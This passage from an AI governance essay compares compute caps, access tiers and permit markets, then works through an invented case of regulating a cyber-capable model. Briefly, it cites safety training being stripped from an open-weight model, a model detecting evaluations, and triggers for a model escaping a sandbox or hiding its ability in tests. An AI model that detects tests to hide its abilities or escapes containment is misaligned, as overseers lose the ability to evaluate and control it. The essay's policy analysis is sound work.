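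Toh and Jain claim that neither a capability ceiling nor an access limit is enough alone, though they argue for this rather than derive it. With only a ceiling, everyone could get every ability below it, including some that are harmless for most users but dangerous for a few to have. With only an access limit, approved customers could operate systems that nobody should operate. The argument holds if some systems are too dangerous under any conditions of access. In the earlier illustration, a working quota made the cap unnecessary when misuse by customers was the only harm.

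They have more evidence for keeping frontier models hosted. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from the open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. A developer can test a model before publishing its weights, but a regulator can learn little from that test about the versions that others then make.

The framework's main weakness is that it leaves the difficult choices open. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies assign the tiers, but give no value for Cₘₐₓ and no way to calculate B. An approved customer would face no set quota or price. The access boundary covers people who obtain a system from its developer, so the ceiling would be the main limit on risks from the developer's own research. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish anyway.

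### Tradable permits

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would issue tradable permits for inference and leave training unrestricted. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies, not prevent misuse. Large users of computation would get free permits each year:

Permits = recent operations × benchmark energy per operation × adjustment

The adjustment could reward clean electricity or penalise past violations. Companies could sell spare permits or save them for later years, and would face heavy penalties for exceeding their permits.

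Suppose a company recently performed 100 units of operations. If the benchmark and adjustment are both 1, it gets 100 permits. If it uses 0.8 units of energy per operation, it can repeat that work with 80 permits and sell the other 20. A company that uses 1.25 units per operation must buy 25 permits to do the same work. Efficient small companies would therefore earn money by selling permits to wasteful large ones.

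Bornstein and Bedi also prove that a company performs fewer operations under trading. They assume that performance improves with the number of operations *x*, and that the remaining loss is x^(−k). An operation costs *a*, and the permit for it could be sold for *b*. The company then chooses:

Without permits: x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With permits: x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If *k* is 1, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.03, the company cuts its operations from 10 to 5. Even a company with plenty of free permits cuts back, because it can't sell the permits it uses.

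The proof takes the permit price as given. But permits have a price only if they are scarce, and under the allocation formula companies receive more of them as their use grows. A company that halves its energy per operation can also perform twice as many operations with the same permits. The design may save electricity, but to limit total use, a regulator would have to fix the total number of permits and count operations instead of energy. Even then, as with tradable tokens, equal amounts of computation don't do equal harm.

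In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph responds with risk-weighted permits for high-stakes training runs, the stage that Bornstein and Bedi exempt. Suppose a run uses 100 units of computation and a permit costs $10 million. A developer with strong safeguards might have a multiplier of 0.8 and need 80 permits, while one with weak safeguards might have a multiplier of 1.5 and need 150. The safer developer would pay $700 million less than the other, which gives developers a strong reason to invest in safeguards.

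But the developer needs its permits before the run, when nobody can test the resulting model, so the multiplier would have to depend on the developer's security, plans and earlier models. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and would keep other rules alongside the permits. Developers might split a run into pieces below the threshold, and regulators might issue too many permits, as the European Union did when it opened its carbon market in 2005. The carbon price crashed and did not recover until regulators tightened the cap.

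Christoph would enforce the system with random audits and rising penalties. If auditors inspected one run in ten and always detected cheating in the runs they inspected, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter a developer that could save $100 million by cheating.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs. Its entries on price and access come from the reasoning above because no regulator has implemented any of these designs.

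| Design | Harm targeted | Quantity measured | Effect on price and access | Ways around | Institutions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| felipecalerof | Catastrophe from rapid progress, and job losses | Research and training operations, and use by model capability | Tax raises prices, most for strong models | Splitting companies, relabelling research, open-weight models | Compute auditors, model testers and a tax authority |
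| Lifland and colleagues, with audits by Larsen and Dean | Loss of control and other catastrophe from rapid progress | Shares of computation | More supply lowers prices and widens access | Outside machines, capability work labelled as safety work | Auditors with permanent access |
| Toh and Jain | Misuse, and systems nobody can control | Capability, autonomy, field and safety | Access narrows as risk rises, with no direct effect on price | Stolen or published weights, false identities | Independent testers and bodies that assign tiers |
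| Bornstein and Bedi | Emissions and unequal access to computation | Energy and operations used for inference | Permits add to the cost of use, but efficient firms gain | Moving abroad, misreported operations | Permit registry, exchange and inspectors |
| Christoph | Catastrophe from high-stakes training | Training operations weighted by risk | Training costs more, and customers may pay part of it | Splitting runs, flattering evaluations | Permit market, evaluators and random audits |

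A regulator could combine minimum shares, which would slow research and make current models cheaper, with tiers, which would keep the most dangerous abilities from customers who have not passed vetting. The tiers need reliable model tests and the minimum shares need reliable computation records, so a failure in one system would not automatically disable the other. But both depend on honest inspectors. Lorica warns against private testers who work like credit rating agencies did before the financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that graded their securities.

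### Choosing controls for a model with high cyber ability

Suppose a laboratory has just finished a new version of Model M. Evaluators give it 100 attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and it succeeds 60 times. The best open-weight model succeeds 10 times. Model M shows no unusual ability in biology. These results and the rules below are invented.

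The regulator deals with the laboratory first, because controls on customers would not prevent theft or an escape. Until outside evaluators have tested Model M's containment, the laboratory must keep the model off the open internet and may not use it for research on a successor. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes a partial precedent, in which OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking.

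The same case shows why the rules must cover inconclusive tests. Astra could tell about half the time that evaluators were testing it. The evaluators told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. For Model M, an inconclusive result keeps the existing limits in place for up to 60 days. The regulator must then extend or lift them and publish its reasons, so that an inconclusive test doesn't lead to automatic release or an indefinite ban.

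Once Model M passes the containment tests, the regulator allows sales in two versions. Any customer may buy the public version, which sends requests for cyberattacks to a weaker model. Vetted defenders get the full version with a quota of 500 million tokens a month, enough for five simulated attacks on their own networks. An attacker who passed vetting could expect about three successes a month if real networks were as easy to break into as simulated ones. The quota limits the number of victims but can't prevent the first attack, so the laboratory must also monitor approved accounts.

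The regulator pays for small hospitals to use approved security firms, and gives larger quotas to companies whose software many others depend on. It does not tax Model M, because criminals who expect a large ransom would pay the tax, while hospitals might not be able to afford it.

These restrictions are useful only for a limited time. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, and most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones closely. Restricting Model M gives them less to copy, so it may widen the gap somewhat. The regulator sets the limits to expire after six months unless it renews them.

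felipecalerof suggests automatic circuit-breakers because officials may react too slowly to rapid progress. The regulator announces the following triggers before the first sale.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Outsiders get the public version to succeed in at least 20 of 100 attempts | Suspend that version until a repaired one passes the same test |
| An approved account takes part in a real attack | Close the account, halve quotas for similar customers and check them again |
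| Model M escapes a sandbox or hides its ability in a test | Stop internal use and work on a successor until evaluators approve a fix |
| Software makers have repaired 90% of the serious flaws that Model M found | Offer the full version to any customer with a verified identity |
| An open-weight model succeeds in about 60 of 100 attempts | Lift defenders' quotas at once and review the other access limits within 30 days |

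The trigger for the public version needs to allow for chance. If that version's real success rate were 10%, no higher than the open-weight model's, it would still succeed more than ten times in about 42% of such tests, but it would reach 20 successes only about once in 500 tests. A trigger at 20 therefore avoids most false alarms, though it would miss some smaller failures of the safeguards.

When an open-weight model catches up with Model M, quotas on Model M mostly hold back defenders. The regulator then has a reason to widen access, but not to let the laboratory build a stronger model. Any successor stays under the research cap until the laboratory has an approved safety case, which must cover what went wrong with Model M. In the meantime, the laboratory can use any spare chips to serve customers.

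The regulator would need clear legal powers to do all this. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* pointed out that when the government approved customers for GPT-5.6 in June, it had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July, would let the government suspend development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power might cover an escape by Model M. Routine quotas, scheduled reviews and a cap on research would probably need separate authority, or the laboratory's consent.
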